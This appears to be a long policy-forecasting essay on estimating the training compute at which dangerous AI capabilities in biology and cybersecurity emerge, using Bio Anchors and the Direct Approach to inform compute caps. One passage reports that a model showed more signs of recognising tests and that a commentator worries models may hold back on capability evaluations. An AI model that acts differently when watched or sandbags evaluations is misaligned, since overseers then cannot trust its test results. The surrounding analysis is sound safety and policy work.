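The last two rows can't describe a transformative model. Many developers had trained models with more than 6×10^23 FLOP by 2025, yet the economy isn't growing ten times faster. The simplest explanation is that a catch-up rate applies only after some model has the capability. A forecaster should therefore use a frontier rate to estimate when a dangerous capability first appears, and a catch-up rate to estimate how soon others could reproduce it with less compute.

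### How far to trust the rates

Measurements of algorithmic progress are uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by someone who worked on some of them, gives a guess that required compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If that interval applies to the average rate over six years, it alone spreads an adjusted 2020 estimate over more than eight orders of magnitude. Some of the statistical models also assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the time-horizon forecasts, argued that this assumption could make one estimate up to nine times too high.

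Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, criticized the catch-up figures. He pointed out that the rates for individual scores ranged from almost no progress to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on which compute estimates the author included. He also thought that later models were more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. But he withdrew his claim that two inefficient models had produced the result, and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

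The two then made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. The MIRI author predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted about 3×10^23. Their central estimates imply 20-fold and 13-fold falls in training compute, so they disagreed largely about how much of such a fall to call algorithmic progress.

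Dividing by a constant may also be the wrong calculation, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. In small experiments, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain was more than 20,000-fold. The switch to Transformers accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from the Chinchilla paper's better balance between parameters and data. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the same researchers, puts the combined gain from most of the other innovations tested at under tenfold.

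These results come from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. If it holds, it affects both forecasting models. Cotra's starting point was GPT-3, which was already a Transformer, so a forecaster updating her 2020 estimate can't count the switch to Transformers again. The threefold rate, however, is an average over 2012 to 2023, which includes that switch. The Chinchilla correction is also easy to count twice. It raised Cotra's data requirement about fourteenfold for a network of fixed size, but the same discovery counts as a saving in the measured rates, which hold performance fixed. A forecaster has to choose one treatment.

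In the Direct Approach, an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale would change the exponent in the scaling law. The compute requirement depends so steeply on that exponent that a rate of algorithmic progress measured on small models could badly understate how far a requirement of 10^35 FLOP would fall.

Better data is the other likely source of progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most of the recent gains to it, citing the billions of dollars developers spend on filtering text, generating examples and building practice environments. Its author doubts that either explanation fully accounts for the measured rates of progress.

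Davidson and colleagues estimate, in figures listed by Epoch AI, that each technique applied after pre-training usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The catch-up figures include the gain from letting a model reason for longer at run time, which takes no extra training compute.

### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames most of the error in Cotra's dates on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions in Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices moved roughly as they expected, but algorithms improved threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold they had assumed. On a logarithmic scale, that assumption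 accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

Alexander notes that Cotra's sensitivity checks gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who complained that the model used single values instead of distributions for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. Anyone retargeting Bio Anchors can fix that by drawing r from a distribution as well.

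*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It says that averaging several anchors only helps if the method that produced them was sound, and that an anchor based mostly on computation by nematodes shows it wasn't. It also attributes much of the recent speed-up to run-time compute, because GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that run-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it doesn't change the long-run picture much.

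The predicted date can't settle this argument, because a high compute requirement that falls quickly and a low one that falls slowly can give the same year. They have different consequences for a cap on training compute. Suppose one forecaster starts with a requirement of 10^31 FLOP in 2020 that falls by a factor of three each year, and another starts with 5.5×10^28 FLOP that halves every three years. Both reach about 1.4×10^28 FLOP in 2026. By 2030 the first would expect a requirement of about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, and the second about 5×10^27, roughly thirty times as much.

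### Whether a general rate fits a dangerous capability

Alexander attributes Cotra's mistake partly to the task she chose, matching a 2012 image classifier, which was easy by 2019. He writes that measured progress is an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks, such as those at the frontier of AI, than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce compute. If this is right, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall quickly if the capability is just beyond today's models, and slowly if models have had it for years.

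The catch-up data don't show a clear pattern of this kind. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall was 16-fold for models scoring at least 5 on the index, 9-fold at 20, 210-fold at 25, 16-fold at 40 and about 6-fold at 60. Some of these figures are based on only two or three models, so the differences may be noise. Older evidence from other fields is uneven too. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarises the 2013 survey that Christiano knew, describes inconsistent gains in some optimisation problems and faster recent progress in some vision tasks.

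If better data drives much of the progress, the rate of progress in a skill depends on whether developers want that skill. They have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, which probably improves computer intrusion as a side effect. They have no such reason to collect better data on biological weapons, and some may remove any they find. General biology training could still help a model advise a novice, but a rate based on ten widely used benchmarks gives little indication of how much.

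A forecaster could repeat the catch-up method using only cyber scores, recording each year the smallest training compute that reaches a chosen score. This would show how fast the compute needed for that cyber capability falls, but only after some model first reaches the score. Measuring uplift this way would require a trial with people for each data point, and the method can't be used for a capability that no model has yet shown. In these cases, a wide distribution that includes both slow and fast rates is more defensible than a single general figure.

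### Thresholds that fall over time

A compute threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that level. The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4×10^23 FLOP in 2026. If it falls sixfold each year, the same performance would take about 5×10^22 FLOP. The governments lobbying to change the EU threshold want to raise it.

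Catch-up makes this more urgent for the 10^24 FLOP ban that Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so a developer who stayed just under the ban could match it after a year if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or after about five months if it improved 16-fold. Distillation depends on larger models, and stopping new large runs wouldn't remove those that already exist. Aguirre's rule of counting the larger model's compute in the smaller model's total would close part of this gap if inspectors could establish which model produced the training data.

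A treaty could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, for example by dividing it by three each year, or give a technical body the power to lower it. A fixed schedule is predictable, but it will be wrong if the rate of algorithmic progress changes, and the cap might itself change that rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, if the scale-dependence result is right, the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growing compute. Progress could then slow under a binding cap, and a schedule based on the years before the cap would lower it faster than necessary. Gains from better data might continue regardless.

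A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce, because the installations that could break it get smaller and easier to hide. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over four years if it fell threefold a year, and in about 20 months if it fell 16-fold a year.

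## Updating on models that already exist

After a forecaster adjusts an old estimate for better algorithms, part of the distribution usually lies below the training compute of existing models. If those models lack the capability, the forecaster has to lower the probability on those amounts of compute. Cotra made this correction for transformative AI, as did Barnett and Besiroglu. They could rely on everyone noticing transformative AI if it existed, but few people would notice that a model could help with a biological weapon.

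### Cotra's cut

Some of Cotra's hypotheses gave noticeable probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She thought companies would have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model, since it would raise the value AI adds to the economy each year from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. Nobody had trained one, so either the low estimates were wrong or investors had priced AI companies far too low. She calls this an "efficient markets" argument, after the theory that prices already reflect what people know.

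She applied it by multiplying each hypothesis's distribution by a factor that depends on compute, then rescaling each distribution so that its probabilities added up to 1. The factor is 0 below 10^23 FLOP and 1 above 10^27. Between those points it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it is 0.5 at 10^25. In Bayesian terms, the factor is the chance that nobody would have trained a transformative model by 2020 if that much compute had been enough. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion, which a company might well have refused to risk.

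Cotra's update on existing models removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% from each of the others. She also counted each hypothesis's loss against it when she chose the weights.

### The Direct Approach's correction

By 2023 the largest training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP, and Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution gave some probability to smaller amounts. They considered removing everything below 10^25 and rescaling the rest, but the probability would then jump from zero to a substantial value at that point. Someone who learns that 10^25 FLOP falls far short of transformative AI should also become more doubtful about 2×10^25. They wrote that it was unclear whether a principled correction was possible.

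Their solution treats the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, a model of events that happen at random at some average rate. The rate rises as a power of training compute. Epoch AI fixed the exponent at 0.3 in its online model and set the scale so that one arrival a year is expected once compute reaches the requirement R:

Expected arrivals per year = (C / R)^0.3

With this exponent, the rate doubles each time C, the compute of the largest model at the time, increases tenfold. In a Poisson process, the chance of no arrivals is e^−n, where n is the expected number of arrivals so far. Epoch AI used three historical periods: eight years with models of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. If the requirement were 10^25 FLOP, the expected number of arrivals over these periods would be about 1.5, and the chance of having seen none would be 22%.

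The table compares the factors by which the two corrections multiply the probability of each requirement.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's factor | Direct Approach's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10^24 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10^25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 10^28 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 10^30 | 1 | 0.95 |

The Direct Approach's factors are lower partly because larger models existed by 2023. They also depend on the exponent, which Epoch AI chose only to smooth the result. With an exponent of 1, the factor at 10^27 FLOP would be 0.99 instead of 0.68. The exponent determines how much a failure at 10^25 FLOP lowers the probability assigned to 10^27 FLOP, and most of the proposed bans fall between those two values.

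Unlike Cotra's cut, this correction accounts for time. The longer a large model has existed without having a transformative effect, the stronger the evidence, which makes sense if people need time to discover what a model can do. But R is not quite the same as onset compute, because under this model developers could train with exactly R FLOP for a year and still have a 37% chance of not getting transformative AI.

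### Why silence about a dangerous ability proves little

The market argument works only if somebody will pay for the ability and everybody else can see the result. Transformative AI meets both conditions, but the ability to help a novice make a weapon does not. A developer would earn no revenue from it and would risk lawsuits, and a criminal or an intelligence service with such a model would keep quiet about it.

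Developers also hide dangerous abilities on purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Public use of Fable would therefore reveal little about what the model can do without the safeguards. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6.2 models so tightly that they are less useful than their predecessor even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

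Suppose we start with a 50% probability that some existing model has a given ability, then consider that nobody has reported it. If the ability is transformative and would go unnoticed only 1% of the time, the probability falls to 1%. If it is a dangerous ability that would go unnoticed 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

Applying Cotra's cut to a dangerous capability would therefore overstate the evidence, and the error could be large. Most of her hypotheses lie so far above 10^27 FLOP that the cut hardly changes them, but an estimate for a narrow skill may fall within the range it affects. If that estimate has a median of 10^25 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the cut removes half the probability and raises the median to about 10^27. A treaty drafter who relied on the result might set the cap a hundred times too high.

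Cyber capabilities are a partial exception, because there is a legal market for finding software flaws and victims may notice a cyberattack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* attributes a days-long outage of some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack. But an incident like this may not reveal which model the attackers used or how much of the work they did themselves, so it gives little information about compute.

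### What a test result can show

Forecasters therefore need tests of the models themselves, which can have three outcomes. A model may perform the dangerous task or a close stand-in for it, which shows that it has the ability. It may perform so poorly, despite serious attempts to help it, that the developer rules the ability out. Or its results may be too good to dismiss but too indirect to settle the matter, in which case developers say they "cannot rule out" the ability and apply safeguards as if the model had it. They make this decision under uncertainty, without having observed the ability.

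Suppose a forecaster thinks the training compute at which some capability appears is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^22 and 10^30 FLOP. A developer then tests a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Before the test, the forecaster gives the model a 50% chance of having the capability. The verdicts depend on how good the tests are and how cautious the developer is, and the percentages in the second and third columns are invented.

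| Verdict | Chance of this verdict if the model has the capability | Chance if it lacks it | Chance that it has the capability, given the verdict | New median onset (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 20% | 0% | 100% | 10^24 |
| Cannot rule out | 60% | 30% | 67% | 10^25 |
| Ruled out | 20% | 70% | 22% | 3×10^27 |

A verdict of "shown" means that the onset is at or below 10^26 FLOP, but not how far below. The median of 10^24 reflects the forecaster's even spread down to 10^22. To narrow the range, the developer would have to find a smaller model, built with the same algorithms, that clearly fails. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP clearly failed, the onset would have to lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

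A "cannot rule out" verdict moves the median by one order of magnitude. A forecaster who mistook it for "shown" would put the median ten times lower than it should be. The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two percentages, here 60% to 30%. A very cautious developer might give this verdict to every strong model. The ratio would then be one, and the forecaster should not update.

There is still a 22% chance that the model has a capability that was "ruled out", because testers can miss things. One reason is that they have limited time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), while malicious users may have months. The testers did have an unreleased version without safeguards, which matters because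 a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They found mixed changes from earlier models and no step change in biology.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI findings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator thezvi. He notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly and worries that models may be holding back, though he has no evidence that this one did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations of its misalignment assessment, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

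Failures are therefore weaker evidence than successes. Engadget reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its network-attack test on the two Astra models, it stressed that the results showed the models' minimum capabilities.

### The record since 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs, as having High capability in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but that it was acting as a precaution. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

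On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached that level, and two days later it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both announcements concern the same model, so they should be recorded as one crossing at one amount of compute.

Also on 1 September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel ones). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this judgment as held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. In November it again judged its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below CB-2.

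The latest entry, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI placed both at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and Astra is the first model it has released publicly at High in AI self-improvement.

| Date | Model | Developer's verdict | Published training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology as a precaution | None found |
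| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | None found |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | None found |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | None found |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 | None found |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and in AI self-improvement | None found |

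OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical seven months later. If OpenAI's training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, like that of notable models in general, GPT-6 Astra used about 2.4 times as much as GPT-5.3-Codex. Taken literally, the ratings would mean that two very different levels of danger begin at amounts of training compute less than half an order of magnitude apart. That could be true, but a precautionary rating doesn't show when models reached High. GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of it, or an earlier model may have reached it without anyone noticing.

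The verdicts may not be comparable over time either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical level. The same month, Anthropic listed changes to its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. A forecaster who compares a verdict from 2025 with one from late 2026 may be comparing verdicts based on different definitions.

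Outsiders also can't always tell what result would have changed a verdict. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A Bayesian update needs the probability that a model with the capability would have received the same verdict, and nobody can estimate that without a stated cut-off.

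One critic rejects Anthropic's decision that the model is below the company's threshold for AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but the critic considers the two models reasonably close in ability. A forecaster would have to choose between Anthropic's judgment and the critic's.

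Scores are more useful than verdicts because they show how close a model came. OpenAI tested its models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. If Sol took much less compute to train than Astra, the Critical level would begin at less compute than Astra's training suggests. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute either model used, or whether OpenAI trained Sol on Astra's output.

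### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025.

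Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models appeared to help most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also got further on average in each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

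So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have found no significant benefit about 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the same calculation lowers the chance of a tripling from 50% to 22%.

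After the trial, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect is positive. This counts strongly against a threefold improvement and slightly in favour of a small one, so whether it rules out a dangerous level of uplift depends on the threshold. Neither company states its threshold as a number, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help for novices is meaningful.

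OpenAI released ChatGPT agent during the trial. The company's precaution is consistent with the trial result, because OpenAI was guarding against what a model might do for a determined user, while the researchers measured the average help for people who had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and its materials, which makes the tasks easier than in real life, but newer models, more practised users and software built around the models could all increase the uplift. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

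### The missing compute figures

We need a model's training compute to place any of these results on a FLOP scale. Neither developers nor outside researchers appear to have published a figure for the closed models of 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* puts GPT-5 at no more than ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2×10^26 FLOP. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 in August 2025, so the trial may cover models up to roughly that size.

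Extrapolating training compute from older models is risky. Starting from GPT-4's compute and assuming 4.5-fold growth a year from its release gives about 7×10^26 FLOP by the time GPT-5 came out. That is at least three times what GPT-5 actually used, if the upper limit on its compute is right.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide better data. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and disclosed that it had trained for 2.1 million H100-hours. That would be about 8×10^24 FLOP at full speed, but chips rarely run at full speed, so the true figure is lower. OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold in both.

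This "ruled out" verdict comes with an approximate compute figure. It suggests that, with mid-2025 algorithms and OpenAI's own effort, reaching High capability in either field would have taken more than a few times 10^24 FLOP. That fits Scher and colleagues' view that models below their 10^24 FLOP ban were safe at the time. It is weaker evidence about 2026, since the same performance would now take perhaps a third as much compute.

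Persuasion is the other capability that has both compute estimates and published scores. Models with similar compute had widely different scores, so a figure in FLOP would not determine the onset for the closed models either.

The most informative evidence is a failure by one model followed by a success by a slightly larger one, but forecasters can't use it without compute figures. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP failed a test and one trained with 2.4×10^26 passed it using the same algorithms, the onset would lie within a range of less than half an order of magnitude. If each model's compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28, the range would widen to two orders of magnitude. Forecasters would still know which model first passed the test, but a drafter couldn't use that to choose between compute caps of 10^26 and 10^27.

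*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published a different measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested using it to track progress and pace the frontier. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these figures give the loss, which the Direct Approach calculates from compute. Comparing them with test results could show the loss at which a capability appears. Setting a cap in FLOP would also require each model's training compute, and calculating k-performance would require the entropy of the text that OpenAI used.

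*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold. When a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed, a panel of experts would lower the threshold, keeping a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The panel would need to know the training compute of every model it compared, so the treaty would have to require developers to disclose it.

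## A worked estimate for one capability with both models

A long computer intrusion is probably the dangerous capability that best suits both forecasting models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a series of AI models on the same simulated attack and published their scores. Cotra's report came out almost six years before any AI model finished that attack, and Barnett and Besiroglu's about three years before, so a forecaster could have used either to estimate in advance the training compute needed.

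### The test and its scores

The test, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. A success therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended system, and AISI doesn't claim more.

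Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Models with downloadable parameters were some months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

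Ten attempts give only a rough measurement. Three successes in ten would be unsurprising for any true success rate between about 7% and 65%. A model with a 10% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all ten about a third of the time, so Opus 4.6 may already have been able to finish occasionally. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so an attacker could afford to keep trying.

For this calculation, a model has the capability if it sometimes finishes the attack within 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens at that limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger budget. A model with less training compute might therefore have finished the attack if given more tokens.

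### The Bio Anchors estimate

Cotra's formula multiplies the network's FLOP per subjective second by the length of one training example and by the number of examples, which is 1,700 × P^0.8. The forecaster has to choose the network size and the example length.

Two of her networks give a range of sizes. The larger, from her main estimate, is roughly brain-sized, with 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^14 parameters. The smaller, from her video-game example, has 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^9 parameters. Its computation is about a tenth of a mouse brain's, which she puts at about 10^12 FLOP/s.

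The longest reasonable example is the whole 20-hour attack, or 72,000 seconds. This assumes that the model learns nothing until the attempt ends. The shortest is 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, which would suit a model that learns mostly from predicting the next word or command. A forecaster could also use one of the attack's 32 steps, because completing a step is a kind of feedback. A step takes 37.5 minutes on average.

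With the brain-sized network, the formula gives about 5×10^35 FLOP for 20-hour examples and 2×10^32 for 32-second ones. With the small network, it gives about 5×10^26 and 2×10^23. The highest estimate is about two trillion times the lowest.

These estimates use a single central value for each input, whereas Cotra drew each input from a distribution, so they don't match her medians exactly. Her median for the short-horizon hypothesis is 10^31 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 2×10^32 above. Choosing a different network changes the estimate by much more than this.

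### The Direct Approach estimate

Here the forecaster has to choose the slowdown factor and k, the number of tokens a judge would need to read to tell the model's work from an expert's. A slowdown of 50 is close to Epoch AI's median of 53.

k could be 500 tokens, about the length of a short written plan, or it could be the length of everything an expert would type. Cotra puts a good typing speed at slightly more than one word per second. At one word per second, 20 hours of typing would produce 72,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens, and a single step would take about 3,000 tokens.

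With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, a k of 500 requires about 4.5×10^24 FLOP and a k of 100,000 requires about 4×10^39. With the refitted constants, they require about 3×10^23 and 2×10^36. Correcting the fitting error divides the first estimate by about 15 and the second by almost 2,000.

Anyone who watched the models work would have estimated more than 100,000 tokens. AISI let them use 100 million, including the tokens they read. Putting that number into the formula with the refitted constants gives about 10^53 FLOP, a trillion times Cotra's evolution anchor. The result is this high because the calculation requires every token of the attempt, including the dead ends, to pass for an expert's.

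### Converting to 2026 algorithms

Adjusting Cotra's figures to 2026 means accounting for six years of algorithmic progress, and adjusting the figures from the Chinchilla constants means accounting for four. The table applies two frontier rates from Ho and colleagues, in which the compute required falls by a factor of three or six each year.

| Choice | Estimate before conversion (FLOP) | 2026, threefold a year | 2026, sixfold a year |
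|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, 20-hour examples | 5×10^35 | 6×10^32 | 10^31 |
| Brain-sized network, 37.5-minute examples | 1.5×10^34 | 2×10^31 | 3×10^29 |
| Brain-sized network, 32-second examples | 2×10^32 | 3×10^29 | 4×10^27 |
| Small network, 20-hour examples | 5×10^26 | 6×10^23 | 10^22 |
| Small network, 37.5-minute examples | 1.5×10^25 | 2×10^22 | 3×10^20 |
| Small network, 32-second examples | 2×10^23 | 3×10^20 | 4×10^18 |
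| k = 500, original constants | 4.5×10^24 | 6×10^22 | 3×10^21 |
| k = 500, refitted constants | 3×10^23 | 4×10^21 | 2×10^20 |
| k = 3,125 (one step), original constants | 7×10^29 | 8×10^27 | 5×10^26 |
| k = 3,125 (one step), refitted constants | 9×10^27 | 10^26 | 7×10^24 |
| k = 100,000, original constants | 4×10^39 | 5×10^37 | 3×10^36 |
| k = 100,000, refitted constants | 2×10^36 | 3×10^34 | 2×10^33 |

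The converted estimates run from 4×10^18 to 5×10^37 FLOP. Any cap that a government has considered falls well inside that range.

### Comparison with the models that finished

Anthropic hasn't published Mythos Preview's training compute, so this comparison uses a rough guess. GPT-5 probably used no more than about 2×10^26 FLOP in 2025, and eight months of growth at 4.5-fold a year would bring a similar model to about 5×10^26 by April 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-4 gives about 2×10^27. Both estimates start from OpenAI models, and Anthropic may use a different amount of compute, so a range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP is reasonable for Mythos Preview.

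Only four of the 24 converted estimates fall within that range. One uses the brain-sized network with 32-second examples and sixfold progress. The other three set k to a single step. The small network with 20-hour examples also gives 5×10^26 before conversion, but that figure mistakenly omits algorithmic progress.

An estimate above the range isn't necessarily wrong, because Barnett and Besiroglu present their estimates as upper bounds. The two estimates for k = 100,000 are correct as upper bounds, but a limit of 3×10^34 FLOP or more wouldn't help a treaty drafter.

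The estimates for k = 500 fail as upper bounds. GPT-4o used about 4×10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate that Hackenburg and colleagues relied on, and it never finished AISI's attack. With two years of threefold progress, the formula puts the requirement in 2024 at 5×10^23 FLOP with the original constants and 3×10^22 with the refitted ones. GPT-4o had used about 80 to 1,200 times as much. AISI did stop GPT-4o at 10 million tokens instead of 100 million, but a model so far above the requirement should have done better even with a tenth of the budget. The ability to write a short plan that passes for an expert's evidently isn't enough to carry out the attack.

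The small-network estimates are harder to test because they apply to a network that spends all its training on one skill, and nobody appears to have published results for a network trained only to attack computers. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyberattack capabilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. Mythos Preview's total training compute therefore includes what went into everything else it learned. A specialised model might need far less, and that possibility should most worry someone setting a cap.

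### Choices that would have given the right answer

We can also run the calculation backwards. If Mythos Preview used 10^27 FLOP and algorithms improved threefold a year, Cotra's formula should have given about 7×10^29 FLOP for 2020. Several pairs of inputs produce that figure:

| Length of one example | Network that gives 7×10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | About 4% of the brain-sized network, or 1.3×10^13 parameters |
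| 20 hours | About 0.06% of the brain-sized network, or 1.8×10^11 parameters |
| 3.6 years | The small network |

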